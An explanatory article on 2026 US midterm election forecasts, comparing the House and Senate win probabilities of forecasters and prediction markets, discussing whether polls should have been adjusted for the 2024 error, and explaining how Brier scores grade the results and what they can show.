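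| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. Three other forecasters, Split Ticket, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ, gave the Democrats an 84% to 93% chance of winning the House. In *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), the polling company Focaldata put their chances at 99% in the House and 67% in the Senate.

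The forecasts of the national vote stayed close to the polls. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, reports that ElectIt, a team from Harvard and Caltech, estimated the Democratic lead on the generic ballot at 8.8 points, similar to the average for other major forecasters. Silver Bulletin's polling average was 8.9. ElectIt expected Democrats to win 54.0% of the two-party vote, a lead of 8 points. This was slightly closer than the polls showed, but the difference was much smaller than the 2.7-point error of 2024. *Nate Silver says GOP could be in for 'long night'* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a post in which Silver wrote that the final Times/Siena polls "might be wrong again" but pointed to a very good year for Democrats.

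A forecaster's expected margin can't be inferred from the chance of winning alone. If the error in the decisive Senate races had a standard deviation of 4 points, a shift of about 3 points towards Republicans would turn an 80% Democratic chance into an even one. A forecaster who assumed another Trump-year polling miss would therefore get The Economist's even odds. But a model would also produce those odds if it gave more weight to how Republican those states had been in the past, or if it allowed for fewer upsets in a chamber where Democrats had to gain four seats. The markets' slightly lower odds would require a shift of less than a point, and bettors could have had many reasons for caution.

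Adjusting for the 2024 error would have made the national forecast worse without changing who was favoured to win the House. Subtracting 2.7 points from the Democrats' lead in the final polling average would have reduced it to 6.2 points and increased the error from 5.3 points to 8.0. The lead would still have been above the 4 points that FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt thought the party needed for half the seats. In the Senate, a similar adjustment would have left the Democrats with a forecast of about 50 seats and made Republicans the favourites to keep control, which they lost.

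Even the unadjusted forecasts underestimated the size of the Democrats' House victory. Fisher wrote on election day that forecasters expected the Democrats to win about as many seats as in 2006 and 2018 (233 and 235), or perhaps more. Two days later, the Democrats had won or were on course to win between 255 and 260.

Morris graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. For control of the Senate, Silver Bulletin scored 0.032 and FiftyPlusOne 0.043, ahead of Polymarket at 0.056 and Kalshi at 0.060. The Economist, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ scored between 0.13 and 0.23. FiftyPlusOne is Morris's own forecast, but he reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris,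 2026) that a separate analysis by the newspaper ranked it first.

These scores are weak evidence of whether forecasters were right to leave the polls unadjusted. When every forecaster leans the same way and the favoured party wins, the most confident forecast always scores best. A forecaster who had moved the centre 3 points towards Democrats on a hunch would have scored better than all of them. Scoring hundreds of individual races adds less information than it seems to, because most of the polls missed in the same direction. If Republicans had kept the Senate, FiftyPlusOne's 79% would have scored 0.62, far worse than a coin flip.
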